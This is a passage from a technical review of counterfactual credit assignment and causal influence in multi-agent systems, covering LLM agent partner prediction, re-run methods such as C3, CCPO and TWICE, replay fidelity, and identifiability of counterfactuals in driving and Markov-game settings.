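*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of harm. Two language-model agents, one controlling a robot and the other a simulated human, had to complete household chores, such as moving plates to the kitchen, without talking to each other. In half of the settings, each agent had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. The researchers also varied whether agents in the same room could see what their partner was doing and share what they knew about objects. Each setting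 covered 1,000 tasks.

| Model | Neither kind of shared information: without → with prediction | Both kinds: without → with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% → 55.0% | 62.3% → 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% → 72.9% | 77.5% → 72.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4% → 76.0% | 81.1% → 78.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3% → 75.2% | 82.4% → 80.0% |

Prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and shared information. The predictions were often wrong, and some of their apparent accuracy came from naming what the partner was already doing. Accuracy on the type of action fell by more than a third when only the partner's next action counted as correct. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that an agent may leave a chore undone because it wrongly expects its partner to do it. Consistent with this, unnecessary rearrangements fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons even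 as more tasks failed.

Seeing the partner's current state was more useful than predicting its next action. For DeepSeek, seeing the state reduced unnecessary rearrangements from 38.2% of actions to 28.1% and slightly raised the success rate. These results come from single runs of models that were not the strongest available. The agents also made one prediction before choosing an action, instead of predicting a separate response to each candidate action. The test therefore shows that predicting a partner's next action can hurt performance, but it doesn't show that comparing simulated responses would do the same.

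An agent can correct some bad predictions by checking them against what its partner does. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) uses three hypothetical partners that reason to different depths, and chooses among their predictions based on the real partner's past actions. Even knowing a partner's exact aims may not be enough. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025), an agent with uncertain beliefs about its partner's intentions scored 0.6% higher overall than one given the true intentions, and 1.7% higher on SOTOPIA-Hard, although the second figure comes from only 14 runs. The paper attributes the higher scores to more flexible behaviour.

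*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that predict how their environment will respond to each action. It found that the simulations mostly restated what the model already believed about the actions, and were less useful than the true outcomes. If the same holds for conversations, gains like SocialDreamer's could come partly from having the model state its existing judgement of each message, even if it predicts the partner's reply badly.

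## Re-running teams of language-model agents from a recorded point

If language-model agents communicate only through recorded text, a re-run can show how a teammate responds to a different message, so there is no need to predict the response. This works because a language model normally carries nothing over from one call to the next, so whatever it knows about the task so far has to be in its prompt. In the smallest team in *The Trace Is the State*, by Chen and colleagues, a Reasoner reads a maths problem and writes a plan, then an Actor reads both and writes the solution. A program builds the Actor's prompt by pasting the problem and the plan into a fixed template. To find out what the Actor would have done with another plan, the program pastes in that plan instead and calls the Actor again.

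Suppose an agent is about to write a message at point $u$. Let $\tau_{<u}$ be the trace up to that point, and let $S_u$ be everything that could affect what happens next, recorded or not. The trace is the state if, for every message $a$ that one might want to try,

$$P\big(Y,R\mid do(a),\tau_{<u}\big)=P\big(Y,R\mid do(a),S_u\big),$$

where $Y$ stands for all later messages and $R$ for the final reward. In words, somebody who knew more than the trace contains could not make a better forecast. The Reasoner and Actor meet this condition by construction, because their prompts contain only the problem, earlier messages and fixed templates.

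Chen and colleagues call such a re-run exact. The re-runs are exact in the sense that they come from the right probability distribution, so their average result approaches the plan's true value as their number grows. A single re-run need not reproduce the original words, because the Actor picks its words partly at random. It may solve a problem in one re-run and fail in the next, even with the same plan.

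### How C3 scores a message

The method is C3, short for credit assignment by counterfactual continuation. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, collected 84 works up to May 2026 and found only C3 explicitly estimating counterfactual credit for single messages. It works as follows:

1. The algorithm freezes a copy of the agents' current policies, runs the team on a problem and records the trace.
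2. It goes back to the point where one agent was about to write and samples $n$ alternative messages from that agent's own policy.
3. For each alternative $j$, it lets the downstream agents finish the run $c_j$ times and averages the final rewards. This average is $\hat Q_j$.
4. It subtracts the average reward of the other alternatives.

With $C$ continuations in total, the resulting advantage is

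$$\hat A_j=\hat Q_j-\frac{1}{C-c_j}\sum_{k\neq j}c_k\,\hat Q_k.$$

Suppose the Reasoner writes four plans, and the Actor tries each of them four times. The Actor solves the problem four times with the first plan, three times with the second, twice with the third and once with the fourth. The first plan has a value of 1 and the other three average 0.5, so the first plan's advantage is +0.5. The fourth has a value of 0.25 and the other three average 0.75, so the fourth plan's advantage is −0.5.

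The subtracted average is a leave-one-out baseline, since it leaves out the message being evaluated. If it included that message, a good plan would raise its own baseline, and the first plan's advantage would shrink to 0.375. Comparing plans for the same problem also removes the problem's difficulty from the score, so a plan gets no credit just because the Actor would have solved the problem anyway.

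Chen and colleagues prove that the advantage estimate is unbiased if the trace is the state, the alternatives and their continuations are independent, and the number of continuations does not depend on how well an alternative is doing. The last condition rules out saving computation by abandoning an alternative after a few early failures.

C3 estimates how a message affects the final reward through everything the team does afterwards. C3 freezes all policies while it collects the continuations, so the estimate leaves out any effect the message has on what the teammates learn.

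### How much the scores vary

An advantage from a handful of continuations depends partly on luck. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the final reward when the message stays the same. The average over $c$ continuations then has variance $\sigma^2/c$, and the baseline, which averages $(n-1)c$ continuations, has variance $\sigma^2/((n-1)c)$. If the algorithm spends $B=nc$ continuations at this point, the sum is

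$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat A_j)=\frac{\sigma^2}{c}+\frac{\sigma^2}{(n-1)c}=\frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B(n-1)}.$$

With eight continuations split evenly between two alternatives, the variance of an advantage is $4\sigma^2/8 = 0.5\sigma^2$. With four alternatives it rises to $16\sigma^2/24$, or about $0.67\sigma^2$, because each alternative gets two continuations instead of four. When the reward is 1 or 0, $\sigma^2$ is at most 0.25, so the standard deviation of an advantage can reach 0.35 with two alternatives and 0.41 with four. A single estimate can therefore easily have the wrong sign. Training still works because it averages these estimates over thousands of messages.

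According to the formula, two is always the best number of alternatives, but two allow only one comparison. A larger group gives the agent more to learn from, and Chen and colleagues leave the best number to be determined by experiment.

The formula has no term for the number of agents, but a longer chain can still make the estimates worse because a fixed budget has to cover more messages. If a run has a budget of eight continuations and each alternative uses one, there are enough to compare two alternatives for every message in a chain of four, but not in a chain of five.

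To check the formula, the researchers calculated advantages twice from independent continuations and measured how much the two results differed. Across six team designs with 2 to 10 messages per run, the observed variance was 0.90 to 1.07 times the predicted variance.

### Why long chains are hard to score

The researchers also tested whether C3 ranks the same messages in the same order twice. They sampled four alternatives for the first message of a run and continued each one four times. They ranked the alternatives using two of the four continuations, then again using the other two. The correlation between the two rankings is the split-half reliability. The table also shows the signal, which is how much the true values of the alternatives vary, and the noise, which is the variance of an average over four continuations.

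| Team | Reliability | Signal | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 2 agents | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| 2 agents taking 2 turns each | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Planner, 2 parallel solvers, integrator | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Chain of 3 agents | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Chain of 5 agents | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Chain of 10 agents | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

The expected reliability is $S/(S+2N)$, where $S$ is the signal and $N$ is the noise. The noise is doubled because each half has only two continuations. This formula matches all six observed values to within 0.04.

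The formula also shows how much of the drop from 0.64 to 0.01 comes from weaker signal and how much from greater noise. If the ten-agent chain had the two-agent chain's signal but its own noise, its reliability would be 0.44. If it had the two-agent chain's noise but its own signal, its reliability would be only 0.06. The weaker signal therefore explains most of the drop. The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, and the agents after it also receive the original text, so it hardly matters which restatement they get.

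More continuations would help, but by the same formula the ten-agent chain would need over 100 per alternative in each half to reach 0.64. This result applies only to the first message. A later agent that does more of the work might be much easier to score, but the researchers did not measure this.

The averages also exclude cases in which all four alternatives scored the same in either half, since there is no order to compare. For the two-agent chain, this removed 174 of 500 cases, mostly problems that the team always or never solved.

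### Comparison with a trained critic

Re-runs also provide a good estimate of the true value of each alternative, which most multi-agent experiments lack. Chen and colleagues ran 16 fresh continuations for each of four plans on 100 new problems and used the results as a reference. C3 ranked the plans from its own four continuations per plan, and its ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference. A second set of 16 continuations reached only 0.73, so C3 was close to the highest agreement one could expect.

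A critic reached 0.29. It was a small pretrained language model, trained on C3's continuations from 400 other problems to predict the average reward from a problem and a plan. Training it on two or four times as much data did not close the gap with C3. The comparison is a little uneven, because C3 ranked the plans using results from running the Actor on each one, and the critic did not have those results. In practice this is also the critic's advantage, since it can score a new plan without running the Actor. This critic was a poor substitute for re-running, though a larger one might have done better.

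The researchers then trained the two-agent team with three kinds of advantage. MAPPO used a central critic, while MAGRPO gave every message in a run the same score, based on the run's final reward relative to other runs on the same problem. Each method could use eight final answers per problem. C3 arranged them as two plans with four answers each, so it could use the same eight answers to compare both the plans and the Actor's answers to each plan. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over five training runs.

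| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | CMATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 3.3 | 95.3 | 92.9 |
| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 5.3 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| C3 | 82.8 | 8.0 | 96.3 | 93.4 |

C3's lead over MAGRPO of about 8 points on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, is far larger than the variation between runs. The other differences between the two methods are not statistically significant. AIME has only 30 problems, and the untrained team could already solve nearly everything in the last two sets.

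C3's lead depends heavily on a limit of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) per message. When the researchers allowed 2,048 tokens, the untrained team already solved 88.5% of MATH500. MAPPO raised this to 88.9% and C3 to 89.5%, with C3 using fewer training tokens. MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training collapsed. Much of C3's larger lead at 512 tokens may therefore come from learning to finish an answer within the limit. At 2,048 tokens, C3 still had the best average over four benchmarks, 65.3% compared with MAPPO's 64.2%, but this comparison used only one trained model per method.

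### Measuring influence on the reply

A message can change what a teammate writes without changing whether the team succeeds. Chen and colleagues measure this with the same quantity that underlies the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, the mutual information between one agent's action and another's response. If $J$ is the alternative that the algorithm inserted and $Y$ is the downstream text,

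$$\text{influence}=H(Y\mid z)-H(Y\mid J,z).$$

Here $z$ is what the first agent had read, and $H$ is entropy.

Jaques and colleagues could read the probability of each response directly from a network because only a few responses were possible. A language model can write a practically unlimited number of replies, and two samples with the same meaning will rarely match word for word. Chen and colleagues therefore work with simpler summaries of the reply. The summary that takes the least computation is whether the final answer was correct. If the Actor succeeds in three of four attempts with one plan and one of four with another, its overall success rate is one half, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.693 nats. Once the plan is known, the entropy is 0.562 nats for either plan, so the estimated influence is 0.131 nats.

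Small samples tend to inflate this estimate. The researchers approximate the inflation as $(n-1)/(2C)$. With two plans ($n=2$) and eight continuations ($C=8$), this is 0.063 nats, nearly half of the value in the example.

Measuring influence by correctness also misses many changes. If the right answer is 20, and one plan always leads the Actor to answer 12 while another always leads it to 15, the choice of plan strongly affects the answer but the reward is always zero. Chen and colleagues therefore also calculate the influence on the final answer. For the first message in the three-agent chain, this influence averaged 0.36 nats over 150 problems, after a correction for small samples. This is still a lower limit on the influence on the full reply, because two different solutions can end in the same number.

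C3 uses influence only as a diagnostic, not as a reward. A value near zero suggests that the downstream agent is ignoring the message, in which case there is little credit to assign. As with the original influence reward, a high value does not show that the message helped.

### Deleting an agent's contribution instead

Researchers can also remove a message and see how the team does without it. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) use this in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* to stop agents from free-riding. If a team shares one reward, an agent that writes a useless plan gets full credit whenever its partner solves the problem anyway. In some of their untrained pairs, the partner even did better alone.

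Their method, CCPO, works with a Thinker that writes out its reasoning and a Solver that gives the answer. For each problem, the Solver answers four times with the Thinker's reasoning and four times without it. The Thinker's contribution to a run is

$$\Delta=R_{\text{joint}}-R_{\text{solo}}.$$

The Thinker's contribution is +1 if the Solver is right with the Thinker's reasoning and wrong without it, 0 if the reasoning makes no difference, and −1 if the Solver is wrong with it and right without it. CCPO rescales these contributions using a running average and limits extreme values before using them for training. The Solver's reward combines its joint and solo results, with more weight on the joint result if the Thinker has been useful in the past. Deletion is even simpler in a team that votes, because the algorithm removes one vote and recounts without generating any new text.

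Li and colleagues compared CCPO with ReMA, a method that gives both agents the shared reward. On MATH500, CCPO did better with all four language models they tried, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points, or 5 to 11 of the 500 problems. They did not report how much the results varied between training runs. On other benchmarks, ReMA often did better. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, for instance, CCPO solved 45% of the AMC23 problems and ReMA solved 57.5%. A team of three voters answering logic questions scored 45.0% when trained with CCPO and 43.5% when trained with a shared reward.

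They also deleted the Thinker's text after training, to see whether the Solver had learned to ignore it. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 61.0% to 56.4% with the smallest model and by less than two points with two larger ones. The Solvers were using the reasoning, but kept most of their accuracy without it.

Chen and colleagues object that deletion measures the wrong quantity. Suppose the Solver succeeds 70% of the time with plan A, 50% with plan B and 40% with no plan, and the Thinker writes A and B equally often. Compared with the Thinker's average of 60%, A is worth +0.1 and B −0.1. Deletion compares each plan with no plan, which gives +0.3 and +0.1. More runs of the Solver would make these two figures more precise but would not bring them closer to +0.1 and −0.1.

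Their proof starts from what the downstream agent reads. If its prompt contains the deleted agent's message word for word, a prompt with the message missing could have occurred in a normal run only if the agent had written nothing. The total variation distance between the normal prompts and the prompts after deletion is therefore at least

$$1-P(\text{the agent writes an empty message}).$$

Language-model agents almost never write an empty message, so this distance is close to 1, its maximum. The resulting error in the credit is at most this distance times the range of the downstream agents' expected rewards. Neither factor depends on the number of rollouts.

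A large change in the prompt need not cause a large error in the credit. Chen and colleagues measured the error for the first message on 150 problems in the three-agent chain. In the 52 cases where the message had a relatively strong influence and the alternatives had different estimated values, the average error was +0.02 because positive and negative errors nearly cancelled out. The average absolute error was 0.20. Part of that is sampling noise, which makes the average absolute error positive even when the true error is zero. When influence was high and all four alternatives had the same value, the error was exactly zero in 22 of 23 cases.

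Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo reward leaves the expected policy update unchanged, because the Solver's solo answer does not depend on what the Thinker wrote. This proof and the earlier one are both correct, although they seem to conflict. In the example, deletion adds 0.2 to the credit of both plans, so A remains 0.2 better than B and the Thinker still learns to prefer A. The extra 0.2 matters when comparing credit across agents or problems, where its size can differ. Li and colleagues' proof covers the simple difference $\Delta$, but CCPO's later rescaling can change how much weight different problems get.

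To find out whether a team needs a Thinker at all, one has to delete the Thinker and run the team without it. C3 cannot show this because it compares an agent's messages only with others that the same agent might have written. The credit it assigns therefore averages zero, even if every message does harm.

### Giving both branches the same luck

When C3 continues two plans, the Actor makes fresh random choices each time, so one plan may look better only because the Actor happened to phrase its solution more carefully. The same problem arises in MAGIC's simulations, where using the same random draws in every branch would prevent it. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) applies this fix to language models. Its method, TWICE, has so far been run only on single agents, mostly ones that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. In these runs, the agent's own later turns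 take the place of the downstream teammates.

A language model gives each possible next token $v$ a score $\ell(v)$. One way to sample from these scores is to add random noise and pick the highest total:

$$\text{next token}=\arg\max_v\big[\ell(v)/T+\xi(v)\big],\qquad \xi(v)=-\ln(-\ln r_v).$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, and each $r_v$ is a random number between 0 and 1. This noise, called Gumbel noise, gives every token exactly its usual probability. TWICE samples a new search query at one turn, then reuses the original noise for all later turns.

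Suppose the model's next word is "yes" with probability 0.8 after one query and 0.7 after another. If the two branches sample with separate noise, they pick different words 38% of the time. Shared noise reduces this to 10%, which is the actual difference between the two probabilities.

The two branches have to use the same noise at corresponding places, even if one has more text. TWICE therefore labels the noise by turn, line and position within the line, so an extra word in one branch misaligns the noise only until the next line. With a single random seed for the whole run, an extra word would shift all the noise after it. This simpler version lost about half the correlation between the branches.

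Sharing noise multiplies the variance of the estimated difference by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ measures how strongly the outcomes of the branches correlate. Surio and colleagues measured an average $\rho$ of 0.57, so the variance fell to 43% of its value with separate noise. With separate noise, the same precision would require about 2.3 times as many pairs of branches. The correlation was highest, at 0.72, for choices that made almost no difference, and only 0.21 for those that mattered most. Sharing noise therefore helps most with small effects, which luck can easily hide.

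To check the credit estimates, the researchers ran 128 rollouts for each of 1,036 choices. Among the choices with a non-negligible effect, TWICE gave credit of the wrong sign 6.9% of the time, compared with 21.7% for a method that compares branches with separate noise and 18.6% for VinePPO, which estimates values from several independent rollouts at each turn. Compared with VinePPO, TWICE generated 68% fewer extra tokens and took 152 seconds per training update instead of 262.

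The agents also learned to answer more questions. On seven benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 42.7% with TWICE, 40.8% with VinePPO and 37.4% with GRPO, which gives every turn in a run the same credit. GRPO generated the fewest tokens, but doubling its number of runs raised its score only to 38.1%. Giving each branch its own noise, with the rest of TWICE unchanged, lowered the average to 41.2%.

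TWICE works best when tools return the same result for the same request. Randomly replacing 30% of the retrieved passages lowered $\rho$ to 0.36, but the credit remained unbiased because every branch was still a valid run. The credit should also remain unbiased in a team if all the agents use the labelled noise, but the savings could be smaller because each agent's reply gives the branches another chance to diverge.

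### When a re-run goes wrong

Re-running fails if something outside the trace affects what follows. For example, an agent might keep private notes from earlier tasks and update them while it works. If a program restores only the messages, the agent answers the alternative message using notes it made after reading the original. Chen and colleagues therefore require a system to record its agents' memories, every choice of which agent acts next, and the inputs, outputs and side effects of every tool. A purely random component can draw a new value in each re-run, which adds noise but no bias. If nobody can show that a system meets these conditions, Chen and colleagues treat it as having hidden state and offer no guarantee.

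Restoring an agent's text also does not restore the outside world. A coding agent's trace may contain the command that deleted a file, but putting that command back into the prompt does not delete the file again. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) instead started a fresh copy of the software environment and reran all the recorded commands. In 707 of 708 branches, every command returned the same status code as before. This is good evidence that the method works for isolated software, although matching codes do not prove that every file was identical. The method would not work for an agent that had sent an email or bought something.

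Gonuguntla's experiments used single agents and changed the language model that continued the run, rather than a message. They show why a recorded reply cannot replace a new one. After an early change of model, the next action differed from the recorded one in about three-quarters of branches. An evaluator that predicted the result from the new model's separate run on the same task missed all three successes and predicted two that did not occur. These counts are small because the models solved hardly any of the tasks.

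Even when the same model continued the run, it often departed from its recorded actions, although Gonuguntla had set the temperature to zero, which should make the model always choose its most likely token. One model departed in over 90% of re-runs and another in about half. The two models differed in size and in how the software compressed their parameters, so it is unclear which difference explains the gap. An experimenter therefore has to re-run the original message too, and compare the alternatives with those re-runs instead of with the single recorded result.

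Some of this variation comes from rounding. A computer rounds intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on which other requests the computer is processing and on whether the model reads a text all at once or generates it token by token. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) tests whether this affects credit and names C3 among the methods that assume a text prefix restores the exact situation.

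He chose tokens where the model had nearly picked something else, tried the alternative and compared the results over several continuations. He did this twice from the model's saved internal state and once by feeding it the text again, with the same random seeds each time. In the main test, whether the credit was positive, zero or negative differed between the two runs from the saved state in 15.1% of cases. Feeding in the text again raised this to 33.8%. Most of the changes were to or from zero, and only 3.9% of cases switched between positive and negative.

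The errors were as likely to raise the credit as to lower it, so averages over many tokens were hardly affected. The errors matter more to a researcher looking for the few decisive tokens in a run. Matteson selected tokens with large estimated effects, and the selection changed considerably when the text was fed in again. In a smaller test with software that always adds numbers in the same order, all the differences disappeared.

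C3 is probably less exposed to this problem than methods that restart in the middle of a message. Its agents also read their context as a new prompt in the original run, so a re-run does not replace a saved internal state with newly read text. Other requests on the computer can still change the rounding, but the same software would remove that difference too.

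## When a simulated alternative measures a causal effect

Even a perfect predictor can give a wrong answer about influence, though better predictors would remove many of the errors described so far, from drifting rollouts to rounding differences in re-runs. The predictor may have learned from records in which something unseen affected both agents. The question may be impossible to answer with any amount of data. The predicted change may also be real but have nothing to do with the teammate's decisions.

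### Hidden common causes

The warehouse bell affects both robots, so it is a hidden common cause if it is missing from the logs. A model trained on those logs accurately predicts what happens after A signals as usual, but it overestimates how often a forced signal would bring B.

*Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes how an agent using such a model can mistake its own action for evidence about the world, an error the paper calls a delusion. Suppose a sequence model trained on the logs controls A and picks a signal when no bell has rung. On the next step, the model treats that signal as evidence of a bell and predicts that B will arrive. To avoid this, the agent has to treat its action as an intervention, which provides no evidence about the bell. The problem does not arise if no hidden factor links actions to observations.

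*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) measures the gap between correlation and causal effect for two trained agents. Each agent moved through a T-shaped maze with a reward at one end, and the floor type always matched the reward's location. When the reward was on the left, both agents went left with probability 0.996. The researchers then moved the reward at random without changing the floor. When the reward was on the left, one agent still went left with probability 0.996, but the other did so with probability only 0.536, because it had been following the floor. A model fitted to the original runs would predict both agents' behaviour in those runs almost perfectly, but it would be badly wrong about how moving the reward affects the second agent.

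### Predicting how another driver will react

A self-driving car's planner needs to predict what another driver will do if the self-driving car takes a certain path. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) trains a model to predict the other car's path given the first car's future path. In recorded traffic, however, the first car's path is partly a response to the other car.

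Suppose the other driver brakes half the time. Drivers in the recordings accelerate 90% of the time after seeing the other driver brake and 10% of the time otherwise. The other driver therefore braked in 90% of the recordings in which one's own car accelerates. Because the braking came first, accelerating didn't cause it. If the planner accelerates regardless of what the other driver did, the other driver will have braked only half the time. A planner that relies on the 90% figure could wrongly conclude that accelerating makes others brake.

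Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, show how treating a robot's planned action as an observation can give a wrong prediction. They simulate two cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human's car travels at 8 metres per second and the robot's at 5, so the human would arrive first and has the right of way. The robot plans to accelerate hard and go through. Conditional on that plan, the human is predicted to always yield and the cars never to collide. When the robot carries out the plan, the human brakes later than predicted and sometimes doesn't yield at all. The prediction is wrong because it assumes a driver who knows the robot's plan in advance. More training data would not have corrected this, because the researchers computed the prediction from the same driver model that controlled the simulated human.

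In an interventional prediction, the other driver instead reacts only to what has happened so far. Tang and colleagues test whether a model wrongly uses the robot's later actions to predict the other driver's earlier ones. They split six seconds of the robot's planned path into three equal parts and measure how much each part improves the prediction for the first two seconds. If the prediction is interventional, the second and third parts should not improve it.

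When the test was applied to Trajectron++, a widely used predictor, the later parts each contributed about a third as much as the first to the accuracy of the predicted position at the end of those two seconds. One of the model's three input channels summarised the whole planned path before the prediction began. Blocking that channel reduced the contributions to zero on average.

Standard benchmarks favour the faulty model. Information about the robot's plan improved the original Trajectron++ by 13.4% but the corrected version by 4.8%, on a measure of how much probability the model gives to the path actually taken. Recorded drivers respond to each other, so knowing one driver's future helps predict the other's in a recording.

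Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in *MotionLM*, at the self-driving car company Waymo. Their model predicts each car's next half-second of movement only from what all the cars did before, so they could fix one car's path and let the other react step by step. This improved the main accuracy score by 3.7% compared with ignoring the fixed path. Giving the model the whole path in advance improved the score by 8.2%, but largely through predictions that make no sense as reactions. In their example, a self-driving car has stopped behind another car. A model given the self-driving car's future path may predict that it is safe to drive forward, because in recordings a car in that position moves only when the one ahead does.

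Step-by-step models are also convenient for planning. *INTERACT* (2026) adapts an existing one to take in the car's own plan, without retraining it.

Respecting the order of events does not remove every hidden cause. If two drivers brake for a pedestrian whom the sensors missed, a step-by-step model can still treat one car's braking as the cause of the other's. Seff and colleagues therefore do not claim that their model captures causal relationships. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the general point that giving a model an action as input does not identify how the world would respond to an action nobody chose. This applies to recent systems such as *ReactDrive* (2026), which learns other drivers' reactions from recordings of the actions drivers actually took.

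### What the influence estimate has to hold fixed

Causal effects are easier to measure for agents trained in a simulator, because the algorithm can record everything that enters their policies. Jaques and colleagues can therefore hold B's memory fixed as well as its view.

The comparison must hold B's memory fixed as well as its view. B can no longer hear a bell that rang a minute ago, but remembering it may still make B more likely to come. An algorithm that compared B's average response after signals with its average response after silences would then attribute some of the bell's effect to the signal. The basic version also requires A to move first, because if the two actions depended on each other in the same step, the causal diagram would contain a loop.

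Agents that learn a model of their teammates have to estimate the effect from observed play, so they need to close every backdoor path. A backdoor path is a route by which something that affects A's action also reaches B's action without passing through A's. One such path runs from the signal back to the bell and on to B. A's action depends on A's view, A's memory and a random draw. Once the model takes A's view and memory as inputs, any remaining variation in A's action comes from the random draw, much as in a randomised trial.

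Jaques and colleagues say that conditioning on the view alone would close every backdoor path in their diagram. This is false if A's memory of an earlier bell still affects its choice, but their model also receives A's memory, so the estimate is unconfounded either way. The same reasoning applies to MAGIC's forward model, but not to a model trained on the behaviour of a person or an outside system that responded to things nobody recorded. If A never signals in some situation, the model can only extrapolate what a signal would do there.

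### Causal Markov games

With human teammates, hidden factors may affect both their decisions and the results. A warehouse worker who suspects the crate is ready may be more likely to come over and more likely to succeed. Visits that workers choose to make will then look more valuable than visits they are ordered to make.

Maiti and Bareinboim (2026), in *Learning in Causal Markov Games*, extend the Markov game to cases where an unobserved factor can affect what an agent is inclined to do as well as the rewards and the next state. An agent's policy may take this inclination as an input, so the agent notes what it was about to do, then decides whether to do it.

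Their main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which hidden circumstances, such as the strength of the evidence, affect both the players' inclinations and their sentences. In one environment, the players' inclinations are right for the circumstances, and following them earns each player 0 per round. In another, their inclinations are always wrong, and following them earns −2.4. An experimenter who dictates the moves would find no difference between the environments, because dictated moves don't depend on the circumstances. In both, the standard equilibrium is for the players to always betray each other, which earns them −1.9. They could earn 0 in either environment by using their inclinations, following them in the first and doing the opposite in the second.

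The researchers prove that for any Markov game in which some agent has at least two actions, one can construct two such environments, one where natural play does better than the equilibrium and one where it does worse. The gap can be arbitrarily large. Simulating an alternative action without considering what the agent was inclined to do can therefore miss most of the possible gain.

Learning to use inclinations takes more data. If every agent's inclination becomes known after each step, the guarantee for Maiti and Bareinboim's algorithm requires more episodes than the one for an ordinary Markov game. The increase is a factor of the number of joint actions squared, which is 625 for two agents with five actions each. If the other agent's inclinations stay hidden, Maiti and Bareinboim's guarantee covers only two players and holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity. In tests on the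 prisoner's dilemma and a movement game with hidden wind, agents that used their inclinations beat agents that ignored them. The problem should rarely arise for neural networks trained together in a simulator, since the training algorithm has access to all the inputs to their decisions.

### Questions that no experiment can settle

Suppose B flips a fair coin and comes to help half the time, whatever A does. There are at least two ways this could work:

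- Heads makes B come and tails makes it stay, after a signal or after silence.
- Heads makes B come after a signal and stay after silence, and tails does the reverse.

Either way, B comes after half of all signals and half of all silences. Forcing A to signal or stay silent gives the same result. The influence reward is zero in both cases, because A's action does not change B's probabilities.

Now suppose A stayed silent and B did not come. Under the first mechanism, the coin must have shown tails, so B would not have come even if A had signalled. Under the second, it must have shown heads, so B would have come if A had signalled. No experiment can tell the two mechanisms apart, because A can't both signal and stay silent on the same flip.

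The counterfactual is not identifiable. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) explains that a counterfactual depends on the unobserved noise behind what happened. The same coin flip has different consequences under the two mechanisms, so they produce different counterfactuals even though every measurable probability is the same.

The probabilities do limit the possible answers. Let $p_0$ be the probability that B comes after silence and $p_1$ the probability after a signal. If B stayed away after silence, the probability that a signal would have brought it lies between

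$$\frac{\max(0,\;p_1-p_0)}{1-p_0}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\min(p_1,\;1-p_0)}{1-p_0}.$$

For the coin, this range runs from 0% to 100%. In the earlier example without the bell's sound, the probabilities were 0.1 and 0.6, so the range is 56% to 67%. The answer of 56% given there depended on assuming that B compares one random number with a threshold. A strong average effect therefore narrows the range, while a weak one can leave it very wide.

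The ambiguity is often harmless for training. A signal never changes B's action under the first coin mechanism, while under the second it brings B half the time and keeps B away half the time. The average effect is zero either way, and only the variation differs. *Look Back* (2026) proves a similar result for the policy gradient, the direction in which training changes a policy. Every causal model that fits the transition probabilities gives an unbiased estimate, and the choice of model affects only the variance. A method can therefore share random draws between branches without knowing which draws belong together. The ambiguity does matter when someone wants to explain a particular failure or assign blame for it.

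### Noise monotonicity

To get a single answer, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume noise monotonicity. Put the possible outcomes of a variable in a fixed order, and let $u$ be the random number behind it. For any given inputs $x$, a larger random number must never produce an earlier outcome:

$$u_1<u_2\quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x,u_1)\preceq f(x,u_2).$$

In practice, one can lay the outcomes end to end along a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and see where the random number falls. Suppose B has three options:

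| B's action | Probability after silence | Probability after a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Come | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A stayed silent and B waited. If the actions are ordered come, wait, leave, then waiting after silence covers the range from 0.2 to 0.5. Coming after a signal covers 0 to 0.5, which includes that whole range, so B would certainly have come if A had signalled. If the order is wait, come, leave, then waiting covers 0 to 0.3 whether or not A signals, so B would certainly still have waited.

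Once someone chooses an order, the assumption makes the answer unique, and the algorithm can calculate it from ordinary probabilities. The assumption doesn't restrict the policies or the environment, because this construction can reproduce any set of probabilities. For the same reason, data on those probabilities can't confirm that the order is right.

A popular alternative, the Gumbel-max model, picks outcomes with the same kind of noise that TWICE uses to pick tokens. It is appealing because an outcome changes only if the new action makes some other outcome relatively more likely. In this example, it gives a 23% probability that B would have come and otherwise has B waiting. So three reasonable models, all consistent with the same table, give probabilities of 100%, 0% and 23% that B would have come.

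Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, found a further problem with Gumbel-max models over several steps. The recorded run provides information about the noise only for next states that could have followed the recorded state and action. Suppose B stayed among the shelves in the recorded run but drives to the crate in the simulated alternative. The events at the shelves may give no information about what would happen at the crate. If so, the simulation from then on is an ordinary forecast, no longer tailored to what happened in the recorded run.

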